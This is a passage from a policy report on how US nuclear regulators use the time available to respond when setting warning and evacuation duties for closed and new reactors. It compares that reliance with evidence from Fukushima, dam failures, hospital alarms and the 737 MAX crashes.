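| 2 | The fuel would take at least 10 hours to ignite | Onsite plan only |
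| 3 | All fuel is in dry storage | A smaller plan for the storage site |
| 4 | All fuel has left the site | None |

The senators' bill would in effect have kept the offsite plans until Level 3. In the later draft of the final rule, NRC staff reply that requirements should fall as the risk falls, and that no safety concern requires stricter ones. They estimate that the whole rule would save a net $4.6 million to $17.1 million, depending on how heavily they discount future costs. That estimate covers many other subjects, such as record keeping and insurance, so it doesn't show the cost of keeping sirens and evacuation plans for another few years.

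The draft also uses the 10-hour test to end most cybersecurity duties, which goes beyond the argument about reaction time. Cybersecurity is partly prevention, and a slow fire doesn't make it harder for a hacker to break in. An intruder who disabled the water-level alarms could also delay detection and use up some of the 10 hours. The NRC can reasonably answer that a fuel pool has much simpler equipment than a reactor, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

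NRC staff sent the draft final rule to the commissioners in January 2024. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still listed it as pending, with publication expected on August 31, 2026. Meanwhile, the agency was rewriting many of its other rules under a presidential order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) summarizes a package that the NRC proposed in September, which would change earthquake design requirements, control-room staff licensing and the use of decommissioning funds, among other things. The summary lists no change to emergency planning at closed plants. Another September proposal would make it easier for owners to extend the time they take to dismantle a reactor (NRC, 2026).

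Since April 29, 2026, the NRC has been able to grant emergency-planning exemptions without preparing an environmental assessment, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. The safety requirements stay the same, but opponents may have one less public document in which to check the agency's reasoning.

### Would an attack leave 10 hours?

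Opponents of the exemptions have long worried about terrorism, and the NRC's own documents partly support this concern. In the draft study, NRC staff wrote that no established method existed for estimating how likely sabotage is, or how much security measures reduce it. They also had not studied an attack that scattered radioactive material directly, such as a truck bomb that wrecked the pool. Such an attack could harm people without a fire, so the heat-up time would be irrelevant. Officials might have only until the wind carried the material to the nearest town to warn people there.

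Travers acknowledged in 2002 that the likelihood of a fire caused by sabotage was unknown and might be greater than staff had assumed. He added that staff were still studying attacks that could shorten the 25 hours. But he judged a large release very unlikely because of stronger security and the time available to respond. Relying on stronger security is sensible, but it is hard to say how much is enough when nobody can estimate the threat. The time available to respond depends on the attackers not interfering with the pumps, the staff or the roads.

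Earlier in 2002 the NRC had ordered extra patrols, larger security forces and tighter control over who could enter. It also required the portable pumps in response to the attacks. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, later studied damaged pools in detail. According to NRC staff, Sandia found that emergency spraying and pumping work, that people would usually have a significant amount of time, and that air can cool fuel much sooner after shutdown than the 2001 study had allowed. Those results address the objection, but they are secret for understandable security reasons, so states and local groups have to trust the NRC's account of them.

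NRC staff say that heating without any cooling is "generally the limiting condition", or worst case. That is plausible if decay is the only source of heat, because the fuel is already assumed to keep all of it. But zirconium starts to give off some heat before it reaches 900°C, and a burning aircraft or fuel truck could add much more. An extra 10% of heating would shorten 10 hours to about nine, and doubling the heating would shorten them to five. In an ordinary leak, the time needed to drain the pool and the heat lost meanwhile would probably offset the extra 10%. An attack that drained the pool suddenly and started a fire beside it would remove much of that margin.

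### Three Mile Island

The dispute about evacuation is harder to settle with calculations, because it depends on how people behave in a real emergency. The accident that led to the warning duties is an obvious test.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and began to drain cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, by which time part of the core had lost its water and was overheating. The plant declared its first emergency nearly three hours after the valve stuck. Operators today would have 15 minutes to declare one, but a time limit does not prevent them from misreading their instruments.

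Officials outside the plant had much longer to act and still struggled. The governor received conflicting advice for two days before recommending that pregnant women and preschool children within five miles leave. Well over 100,000 people left, far more than he had advised to leave. Little radiation escaped, so the confusion did not cause many deaths, but most people would still have been at home if a larger release had happened on the first day.

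The control-room failure is weaker evidence against the 10-hour criterion than it looks. The operators had only misleading signs of how much water was in the reactor, whereas instruments in a fuel pool measure the level directly, and the right response is usually to add water. The failure outside the plant is more relevant, because officials with no dedicated plan had to decide whom to move and when. Counties today have better communications and general disaster plans, which the NRC counts on, but they would still have to make many of the same decisions without having rehearsed them for a radiation release.

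### Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi is a harder test because a natural disaster affected both its reactors and its fuel pools. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Japanese plant's outside power, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators.

At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump kept cooling the reactor for nearly three days without normal power. That gave workers about seven times as long as the NRC's criterion requires, and they knew what they had to do. They used some of the time to lay hoses from fire engines so that they could pump in seawater. On March 14, the accident at neighboring Unit 3 caused an explosion that damaged the hoses and vehicles. Unit 2's steam-driven pump failed soon afterward, and the core melted before the workers could restore enough cooling.

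The pool at Unit 4 resembles the NRC's case more closely. It held an entire reactor core that workers had removed about 100 days earlier. That fuel gave off perhaps 20 watts of heat per kilogram, so it would have reached 900°C in five or six hours if the pool had drained. The pool's instruments had lost power, and an explosion wrecked the building on March 15. The next day the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that he believed the pool had no water left. He was wrong, but nobody could easily check. Crews first sprayed water into the pool on March 20, nine days after the earthquake. The fuel survived because the pool had not drained and water had leaked into it from a neighboring compartment.

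Nine days is too long an estimate of how long workers would need at a closed US plant. The Japanese crews were also fighting three reactor meltdowns, which spread radiation across the site. A plant with no operating reactor nearby would not have that problem. The crews might also have reached the pool sooner if they had been certain it was empty. In 2012, in response to the accident, the NRC ordered plants to install reliable water-level instruments and prepare ways to cool their pools without normal power, and in 2019 it made both general requirements. These orders most directly address the two failures at Unit 4, but they cannot guarantee that a crew will reach its pumps after an earthquake strong enough to break the pool.

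The evacuation around Fukushima also went badly. On the first evening, the government ordered people within 3 kilometers of the plant to leave. It extended the order to 10 kilometers early the next morning and to 20 kilometers that evening, so some families had to move several times. At one hospital and a nearby care home, staff and rescuers took days to get everyone out, and more than 40 patients died during the evacuation or soon after. The patients had left before radiation could seriously harm them, but long bus journeys without proper medical care contributed to the deaths.

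This counts against the idea that officials can safely improvise if they have enough time. Frail patients need suitable vehicles, nurses and somewhere to go, and officials who start looking for these after an earthquake may not find them. But it also suggests that having emergency plans may not be enough. The hospital was less than 5 kilometers from the plant, well inside the area Japan's emergency plans already covered, but those plans did not provide for moving so many bedridden people after a disaster that had also damaged roads and cut communications. If a US county kept its 10-mile zone but never practiced emptying its nursing homes, its patients might fare little better.

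## How are warning and evacuation duties set for new reactors?

A closed reactor loses its emergency planning zone once its fuel has cooled enough, but some new reactors may never have a zone that extends beyond the site boundary. Since 2023 the NRC has let developers of small and unconventional reactors argue for a smaller zone, partly because the developers expect accidents to unfold slowly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed extending that option to all power reactors.

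When a plant declares a general emergency, the most serious class, officials begin the actions planned for its zone without waiting for radiation measurements outside the plant. NRC staff call these "predetermined, prompt protective actions". Officials can also evacuate people farther out, but they would decide on that during the accident. The size of the zone therefore determines how many people a prepared response covers.

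### Where the 10 miles came from

The figure predates the Three Mile Island accident. In 1978, a task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for a distance within which local governments should plan for accidents. According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the task force considered basing the distance on risk or cost-effectiveness, but chose instead to examine the consequences of a range of accidents and determine where planning would reduce people's doses.

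The task force took its accident scenarios from a 1975 study of large water-cooled reactors. Beyond about 10 miles, doses from most of these accidents would be too low to warrant evacuation or sheltering under EPA guidance. In the worst core meltdowns, doses could exceed that level much farther away, but immediately life-threatening doses would mostly occur within 10 miles. The task force also reasoned that officials who had prepared for 10 miles could extend their response if necessary.

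Because the 1975 study found that a major release could begin in less than an hour, the task force wanted some actions decided in advance. When the NRC adopted the 10-mile zone in 1980, it allowed exceptions for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors below 250 megawatts of thermal (heat) output. The NRC reasoned that these reactors contained less radioactive material and would take longer to release it in many accidents. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, La Crosse in Wisconsin and Big Rock Point in Michigan operated with 5-mile zones.

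### What the 2023 rule requires

The 2023 rule covers reactors of up to 1,000 thermal megawatts, reactors of any size that use a coolant other than ordinary water, and some facilities that make medical isotopes. The NRC wanted the rule to account for the "relatively small and slow release of fission products", the radioactive atoms produced when uranium splits.

There are physical reasons to expect a small reactor to have a lower hazard and a longer time-to-harm. An hour after shutdown, a reactor still produces a little over 1% of its full thermal power as decay heat. That is roughly 40 megawatts for a typical large reactor and about 4 megawatts for one with a thermal power of 300 megawatts. A small reactor also has more surface for each unit of heat, so it can lose heat more easily without pumps. But how fast the fuel heats up depends on the decay heat relative to the mass of water, metal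 and fuel that absorbs it. A small reactor with proportionally little water could overheat as quickly as a large one, so low power limits the hazard more reliably than it lengthens the time-to-harm.

Developers who use the rule have different duties depending on where their zone ends. The table combines the regulation's text, reproduced in eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors*, with the NRC's explanation of it.

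| Subject | No zone, or a zone within the site | Additional duties if the zone extends beyond the site |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying officials | Notify organizations that may have to respond | State a time limit and a backup method |
| Informing the public | Be able to issue information during an emergency | Describe a public alerting system |
| Evacuation | Recommend protective actions as conditions warrant | Plan the actions in advance and estimate how long an evacuation would take |
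| Drills | Test the plant's own response | Test it together with outside agencies |
| Local governments' radiation plans | No required plan or federal review | Review by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |

Under the rule, operators propose their own time limit, even for reactors with an offsite zone. The 15-minute limits that apply to today's large reactors are not imposed. Operators must show in drills that they can respond effectively, but the rule does not set how often they must hold those drills.

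### A test of dose and a test of speed

An applicant's emergency planning zone is the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem within 96 hours of a release and where predetermined, prompt protective measures are necessary.

To estimate the dose, the applicant considers how likely each accident is, what it would release and when, and how the weather would carry it. The 96 hours begin with the release, so a long delay beforehand reduces the dose only through radioactive decay. A very gradual release, however, could stay under the limit. Someone at the fence who received 0.2 rem a day would have received 0.8 rem after 96 hours but 2.8 rem after two weeks. Officials would very probably have moved that person by then, which is a reasonable argument for the cutoff, but it assumes an emergency response.

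The second condition depends more on time. The NRC presumes that prompt measures are necessary unless the applicant shows that officials would have enough time, and the ability, to start protecting people as the accident develops. The agency set no minimum number of hours, but it cites as an example a 1988 rule on low-power testing of new reactors, for which it had judged 10 hours between the starting event and a major release to be enough. That judgment also relied on accidents at low power being much less likely and less harmful, advantages that an applicant citing the 10 hours for a reactor at full power would not have.

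The comparison also covers only the time until officials begin to respond, not the time until people are safe. The NRC does not require an evacuation time estimate for a zone that ends at the site boundary. An applicant can therefore get credit for a long time-to-harm without anyone calculating the response time for the surrounding area.

The two conditions are joined by "and", so the zone covers only places that meet both. According to the NRC, prompt measures can be necessary only where the dose could also exceed 1 rem, so the zone is the area where prompt measures could be necessary. Commissioner Jeff Baran (2023), in *Commissioner Baran’s Comments on SECY-22-0001*, asked his colleagues to replace "and" with "or", which would have extended the zone to everywhere the dose could exceed 1 rem, however slowly the accident developed. The final rule kept "and", so a reactor can have no zone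 if its accidents would develop slowly enough, even if they could give people well over 1 rem.

### From accident to zone size at Clinch River

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, tried a similar approach before the rule existed. In 2016 it applied for an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. This type of permit settles whether a site is suitable before the company commits to a reactor. TVA had not chosen a design, so it could not calculate a single zone. It proposed a method for calculating the zone later, along with two emergency plans, one for a zone that ended at the site boundary and one for a zone of about 2 miles.

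TVA's method adapted the reasoning of the 1978 task force. Analysts sort possible accidents by severity and likelihood, leaving out the rarest. For the less severe accidents, including some core meltdowns, the dose at the edge of the zone must not exceed 1 rem. For the more severe ones, the zone must be large enough that people beyond it would be very unlikely to receive a dose that causes early illness or death. TVA tried the method on a small reactor designed by NuScale and found that a zone ending at the site boundary was large enough. The NRC granted the permit in December 2019 but left the choice between the two zones until TVA had a design.

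An example with invented numbers shows what drives the result. Suppose the site boundary is a quarter of a mile from the reactor and the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a rough approximation for a drifting plume. The dose then reaches 1 rem at

distance in miles = 0.25 × (dose at the site boundary in rem)^(2/3)

| Modeled release | Dose at the site boundary | Where the dose falls to 1 rem |
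|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 rem | Inside the site |
| 10 times larger | 6 rem | 0.8 miles |
| 100 times larger | 60 rem | 3.8 miles |

A tenfold error in the estimated release changes the distance nearly fivefold. The likelihood cutoff can matter just as much, because the zone shrinks from 3.8 miles to 0.8 if analysts judge the largest accident too rare to count. Under the 2023 rule, the applicant could then argue that the remaining accident would release nothing for, say, 14 hours, which could eliminate the 0.8-mile zone too.

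TVA later chose the BWRX-300 instead and applied in May 2025 for permission to build one. It produces about 870 thermal megawatts, more than five times the output of the NuScale reactor in the earlier calculation. If the release grew in proportion to power, the distance in the example would roughly triple. The BWRX-300 has different safety systems, so the real change could be smaller or larger, but a site-boundary result for one small reactor doesn't carry over to another.

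A site may also hold several reactors, and the 1,000-megawatt limit in the 2023 rule applies to each reactor module, not to the whole site. Baran and the state of New Jersey wanted the rule itself to address accidents that affect more than one module. At Fukushima, an explosion at one unit wrecked the hoses that workers had laid for another, so analyzing one module at a time could make the worst accident look smaller and slower than it would be.

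### What the July 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's new proposal would generally set the radius of the emergency planning zone at 2 to 10 miles for any reactor. A 2-mile circle covers about 13 square miles, compared with 314 for a 10-mile one. Reactors below 300 thermal megawatts could have a zone that ends at the site boundary without extensive analysis to justify it. Any applicant could instead ask for a case-by-case decision.

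Large reactors, including those already running, could also switch to the 2023 rule. The NRC had left them out in 2023 because they already had a working system and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it. The owner of an existing plant could ask to shrink its zone, but only after the affected state, local and tribal governments agreed. Applicants for new reactors would have to consult those governments but would not need their agreement.

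To support its proposal, the agency cites decades of accident studies suggesting that the 1978 analysis overestimated how large and fast a release would be. It also compares its proposed range with the IAEA's precautionary action zone, which extends 3 to 5 kilometers (about 2 to 3 miles) around large reactors. The IAEA recommends evacuating this zone before any significant release. It also recommends a larger zone, up to about 30 kilometers, where officials prepare to take urgent action. The proposal matches the inner zone but has no fixed equivalent of the outer one. Emergency plans would still have to describe how to protect people farther away.

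**The 300-megawatt threshold is harder to justify by how slowly accidents develop.** La Crosse produced 165 thermal megawatts and Big Rock Point 240, and both had 5-mile zones. A new reactor of either design would qualify for a site-boundary zone under the proposal, even though neither had the features that developers of advanced reactors say slow accidents down. The NRC argues that reactors below 300 megawatts pose very little risk of an acute dose offsite, meaning one high enough to cause early illness. That argument is plausible, but it concerns the size of the hazard. Preventing acute doses is also a less demanding standard than keeping everyone outside the site below 1 rem.

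The NRC adds that calculations of low doses are imprecise. Below 25 rem, the distance at which a given dose occurs can vary by kilometers, possibly more than the zone's radius. The agency concludes that nobody should treat 1 rem as a strict limit at the zone's edge. The same imprecision could also justify a wider zone.

Several smaller changes affect warning and response more directly:

- Many plants now rely on sirens, with a backup in which responders travel through neighborhoods to alert people. The proposal would not require a designated backup where a state uses several methods at once, such as phone alerts, radio and television. These methods do back each other up unless one event disables them together. A long power cut after an earthquake might do so, and responders with loudspeakers would then be more useful than another electronic channel.
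- Operators would no longer have to update evacuation estimates when the population grows between ten-yearly censuses. The NRC says few plants ever met the criteria for an update, and that the estimates already include the effect of population growth.
- The 50-mile zone for protecting food and water would disappear for all reactors, as it already has for those using the 2023 rule. Plans would still have to describe how to keep contaminated food from reaching people.
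- Applicants would no longer submit the emergency plans of state and local governments to the NRC. They would describe their contacts with those governments, and FEMA would not review that description.

Two other rules lead in the same direction. Part 53, a licensing route for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, lets operators choose between the 2023 rule and the older requirements. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 also makes probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances and consequences of many possible accident sequences, central to emergency planning. The separate microreactor proposal has a 1-rem limit, the same dose used in the zone test, so most reactors that qualify should need no offsite zone. Manufacturers could also have standard operating programs approved once and reuse them at many sites.

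None of the July changes is in force yet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date for the final rule and January 26 for the microreactor rule.

### Can evacuation do more harm than radiation?

The NRC's best argument for smaller zones is that evacuation can kill people. Radiation-protection bodies commonly assume that 100 rem raises a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points. If 10,000 people each avoid 1 rem by leaving, the evacuation would prevent about five deaths, mostly decades later. If moving them kills one person in 1,000, 10 would die within days or weeks. If each person instead avoided 25 rem, the evacuation would prevent about 125 deaths and would clearly be worthwhile.

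This supports evacuating a small area automatically and deciding during the accident whether to evacuate anyone else. Whether evacuation helps also depends on who is moved. A 90-year-old nursing-home resident has little to gain from avoiding a cancer that would appear in 20 years, and is among the people most likely to die during the evacuation. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, the NRC will also consider a rule to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency are likely to do more good than harm.

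But this is an argument against evacuating too many people, not against planning. In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History*, Edwin Lyman (2023) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that the remedy for badly run evacuations is better planning. The hospital deaths at Fukushima support his view. A good plan could have a nursing home keep its residents indoors until vehicles, nurses and a destination were ready. A county without a plan would have to work that out during the accident, while deciding whom else to move.

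Lyman also calls the cost of emergency planning modest. The NRC estimated that the 2023 rule would save the industry and the agency a total of $8 million to $15 million, which is little when a single plant costs hundreds of millions or billions. Developers may benefit more from the freedom to build close to cities or to factories that need heat. Lyman objects to that freedom because timely evacuation would be hardest where many people live. A zone that ends at the site boundary would leave more people just outside it in a city than in open country, and neither the dose limit nor the 300-megawatt line depends on how many people live nearby.

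### Would general disaster plans be enough?

FEMA, which reviews local radiation plans, disagreed with the NRC about the 2023 rule. In comments that Baran quotes, FEMA accepted that small reactors could have zones of less than 10 miles but objected to zones that end at the site boundary, because these leave counties with only the "all-hazards" plans they use for any disaster. Baran noted that the NRC had never licensed a commercial power plant with a zone that ended at the site boundary.

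FEMA thought it "open to serious question" whether governments with no experience of radiological planning would respond effectively. It argued that without full exercises, nobody would have demonstrated that they could. New Jersey and an association of state radiation-control directors raised similar concerns. New Jersey added that officials meet one another at regular drills, so they are not calling strangers during an emergency.

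The NRC answered that the skills needed are not unique to radiation. Every state has an emergency-management agency, and national programs have improved disaster planning at all levels of government. The NRC still requires operators to offer site training to outside organizations that may respond. Its answer is fair for tasks such as closing roads and opening shelters, but weaker for interpreting a dose forecast or deciding whether people should stay indoors, which counties rarely do in floods or fires.

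The NRC cited three large recalls, of spinach in 2006, eggs in 2010 and contaminated drugs in 2012, as proof that authorities can remove dangerous products without a zone drawn in advance. FEMA replied that in all three cases the products had already reached the market and had injured or killed people. The comparison is imperfect because investigators learned of those outbreaks only after people fell ill, whereas a reactor operator would normally report a release much sooner. Even so, the recalls show only that authorities can act once they know of a danger, not that they can act before anyone is harmed.

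Baran proposed a compromise under which a commercial reactor could have a site-boundary zone only if the NRC, FEMA and the host state all found in writing that the local response would work. This would have checked the local response at each site instead of assuming it would work everywhere, and it would have added little burden where the county was well prepared. The commission did not adopt it.

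### Who checks the models?

The case-by-case approach depends on calculations for reactors that have little or no operating history. In 2023 the NRC acknowledged that the designs varied too much for it to comprehensively evaluate the possible accidents and releases in advance, so it would review each applicant's analysis instead. This is sensible if the agency has enough time and expertise to find mistakes.

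The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC on reactor safety, wanted an additional check because experience with the new technologies was limited. According to Baran, it recommended that FEMA be able to help review emergency plans wherever the emergency planning zone ended. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to narrow the committee's work. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's reviews would not cover offsite emergency preparedness under the rule, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The commission could still ask the committee for a particular study.

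The NRC is also working under a deadline. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, as described in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The public had 46 days to comment on the July 2026 proposal, which is 553 pages long according to Power Magazine and covers much more than emergency planning. It had 136 days to comment on the proposal that led to the 2023 rule, after the NRC extended the period during the pandemic. The final version of the 2026 proposal is expected three months after the president's deadline, so the NRC has not simply put speed first.

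The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. With fewer experienced staff, reviewers are less likely to notice if an applicant has underestimated a release by a factor of 10, which in the Clinch River example would move the edge of the zone from 3.8 miles to 0.8. The staff losses don't show that any particular zone would be too small.

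### Alarms for accidents that cannot happen

An applicant could instead argue that an accident is impossible, which would make the time available to respond irrelevant. The NRC's rules on criticality alarms illustrate this argument. A criticality accident is an accidental nuclear chain reaction, for example in stored fuel. The first burst of radiation can end in a fraction of a second, so an alarm can't protect the people closest to it. But the alarm can warn everyone else to leave before the reaction continues or resumes.

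Part 70 of the NRC's regulations requires these alarms at many sites that hold enriched uranium or plutonium. Since 1998, reactor owners have been able to avoid the requirement by showing that their stored fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction. A chain reaction sustains itself when *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, is 1 or above. For new fuel in storage racks flooded with plain water, *k* must generally be no more than 0.95. At that limit, a hundred stray neutrons would produce 95 more, then about 90, and so on, until the reaction died out after about 2,000 in total, without anyone having to notice it or do anything.

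This kind of relief is stronger than relief granted because an accident would develop slowly, but only while its conditions hold. The 1998 option applied only to fuel enriched to 5% or less, and developers of some new reactors plan to use fuel enriched to nearly 20%. It also required owners to keep radiation monitors near the fuel in case the analysis was wrong. In June 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its licensing rules for nuclear materials, including parts of Part 70, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects the final version on February 2, 2027. Anyone who wants to remove an alarm on these grounds should have to show which physical limit prevents the accident and what would happen if workers exceeded it.

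Workers exceeded such a limit at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999. Safety reviewers had concluded that a criticality accident could not happen there, so the plant had no dedicated criticality alarm. To save time, workers poured far too much enriched uranium solution into a tank not designed for it. The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours, and two workers later died of radiation injuries. With no plan for such an accident, the village's mayor decided on his own to evacuate about 160 people living within 350 meters. They began to leave about four and a half hours after the reaction started.

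## How do other industries count on reaction time, and has it been there?

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show how often people use the available time well. Dams, hospitals, aircraft, cars and stock markets provide more evidence. People in these fields have between a few seconds and several hours to react, and the rules vary widely in how much they depend on those reactions.

### Dams

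US regulators generally sort dams into three hazard classes by the harm a failure would do downstream, whatever condition the dam is in. The failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill someone. The failure of a significant-hazard dam probably wouldn't, but it could do serious economic or environmental damage, and the failure of a low-hazard dam would do little harm beyond its owner's property. Most states require the owner of a high-hazard dam to have an emergency action plan, with maps of the land that would flood and a list of whom to call, while owners of low-hazard dams usually don't need one.

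Experience supports the lighter treatment. Graham (1999), in *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure*, found that more than 400 US dams failed between late 1985 and late 1994, killing only 10 people. Most of the dams were small. But size is a poor measure of hazard, because dams less than 49 feet high caused 88% of the deaths from US dam failures between 1960 and 1998. A dam can also become more hazardous if someone builds houses below it.

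Graham worked for the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many dams in the western states, and he wanted to know how much a longer warning reduces deaths. These are some of the failures he listed, with the warning people received before each dam gave way.

| Dam | Warning | People at risk | Deaths | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin Hills, California, 1963 | 78 minutes | 16,500 | 5 | 0.03% |
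| Teton, Idaho, 1976 | 75 minutes | 25,000 | 11 | 0.04% |
| Lawn Lake, Colorado, 1982 | None | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, 1972 | None | 4,000 | 125 | 3% |
| Kelly Barnes, Georgia, 1977 | None | 250 | 39 | 16% |
| Laurel Run, Pennsylvania, 1977 | None | 150 | 40 | 27% |

The failures differed in time of day as well as in warning. Baldwin Hills and Teton failed during the day, while Kelly Barnes and Laurel Run failed between 1 and 3 a.m., when most people were asleep. Distance from the dam matters too. The water from Lawn Lake took about two hours to reach and break a second dam, so people farther downstream could still get a warning after the first dam failed. Where Graham knew the victims' locations, half had died within 3 miles of the dam and more than 99% within 15 miles. A flood moving at 10 miles an hour covers 3 miles in 18 minutes and 15 miles in an hour and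 a half.

Graham used such cases to estimate what share of the people in a flood's path would die. The mining company OceanaGold reproduces his rates for a flood that destroys houses but leaves trees or wreckage for people to climb onto. About 15% would die with less than 15 minutes' warning, 4% with 15 to 60 minutes, and 3% with more than an hour. In a valley of 1,000 people, 15 to 60 minutes of warning would therefore save about 110 lives compared with less than 15 minutes, and more than an hour would save about 10 more.

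Those two lower rates assume that people have only a vague idea of how bad the flood will be. If they understand the danger precisely, Graham suggests rates of 2% and 1%. With half an hour's warning, a clearer message would save about 20 people in the same valley, twice as many as the extra time would.

The rates are averages over a small number of very different floods. The Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2015) replaced them with graphs that measure a flood's severity by its depth multiplied by its speed. According to *Reclamation's Revised Empirical Method*, the graphs are based on 79 data points and require more judgment than the older rates. Still, this evidence is better than what most industries have, because it comes from counts of what happened to people in real emergencies.

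People also may not act on a warning. In 1889, a message that the South Fork dam was in danger went out about three hours before it failed, but people in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, largely ignored it. More than 2,200 people died. At Buffalo Creek, few people reacted to warnings sent after the failure, because at least four earlier alarms had been false.

Even people who want to leave may need more time than they have. In February 2017, officials at Oroville Dam in California feared that an emergency spillway would collapse within an hour and ordered about 188,000 people to leave. Traffic jams kept many of them on the road for several hours. The spillway held, but if it had collapsed within the hour, the time margin for many residents would have been negative.

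The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses many hydroelectric dams, asks owners to compare how soon a sudden flood would reach the nearest people with how long it would take to detect the failure, warn those people and get them out.

### Hospital alarms

False alarms are a much bigger problem in hospitals, where monitors sound them all day. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarms, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 60601-1-8, 2006), manufacturers assign each alarm a priority based on how bad the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would occur.

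| Harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

Harm is "immediate" if it could develop before staff would usually have time to correct the problem by hand. It is "prompt" if they would usually have enough time, and "delayed" if they would have more than enough. The columns therefore compare the time-to-harm with the response time. *Subclause 6.1.2*, a rationale for the table, gives rough ranges of seconds to several minutes for immediate harm, several to many minutes for prompt harm, and many minutes to hours for delayed harm.

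The type of equipment alone can't determine an alarm's priority, because the same pump can pose different risks to different patients. One patient may be getting fluid through a vein to prevent dehydration. If the pump stops, the patient may become dehydrated over several hours but will recover once a nurse restarts it. The alarm gets low priority because the harm is delayed and reversible. Another patient may be in shock and getting norepinephrine, a drug that keeps up blood pressure. The body clears the drug within minutes, so this patient could die soon after the pump stops. The alarm then gets high priority, whether the manufacturer classes the harm as immediate or prompt.

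Under the IEC's rules for medical alarms, a potentially fatal problem drops only one priority level if the harm would be slow. A manufacturer may leave out the alarm only if the harm would be both minor and delayed. The NRC makes a larger allowance for slow hazards, since it lets a closed reactor drop its sirens even though a fuel fire could still do severe harm. When a machine could kill a patient faster than staff could act, the IEC doesn't expect an alarm to be enough. Equipment that delivers treatment must have an automatic safety mechanism where practicable.

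The IEC noted in 2006 that false alarms were the main reason staff turned alarms off. Barbara Drew and her colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, later recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day. The researchers checked about 12,700 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

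Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues measured the effect on response times by filming 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms called for any action, and nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond. They responded faster to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms, so a child in cardiac arrest wouldn't necessarily wait that long. But a patient with a less obvious problem might, and 10 minutes could use up all the time the "prompt" category allows.

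A sounding alarm is weak evidence that someone will respond. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* (2025) cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near misses involving monitor and equipment alarms. In about 40% of them, the alarm sounded but someone missed it, misunderstood it or responded too late.

This gives regulators a good reason to require fewer alarms for slow or minor problems. Each unnecessary alarm makes staff a little less likely to respond to an important one, so removing it can make patients safer. *Subclause 6.1.2* recommends giving each alarm the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. Better sounds can help too. According to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (2025), the standard now favors sounds that suggest their meaning over the older tones, which staff found harder to learn. The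 argument for fewer alarms doesn't apply to sirens around a closed reactor, which would hardly ever sound except in tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after takeoff, one flown by Lion Air in Indonesia and the other by Ethiopian Airlines. All 346 people on board died. In both cases, a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

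Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake and concluded that pilots would correct it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed at least one second for pilots to recognize a failure and three more to start responding. Expecting pilots to act that quickly, Boeing classed a mistaken activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

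The class determined how thoroughly Boeing had to analyze the system. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, Boeing would have needed two more detailed analyses for a higher class. One of them could have shown how much damage a single failure could do. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single failure could activate it. The pilots' expected reaction was thus a credited response that helped justify weaker prevention.

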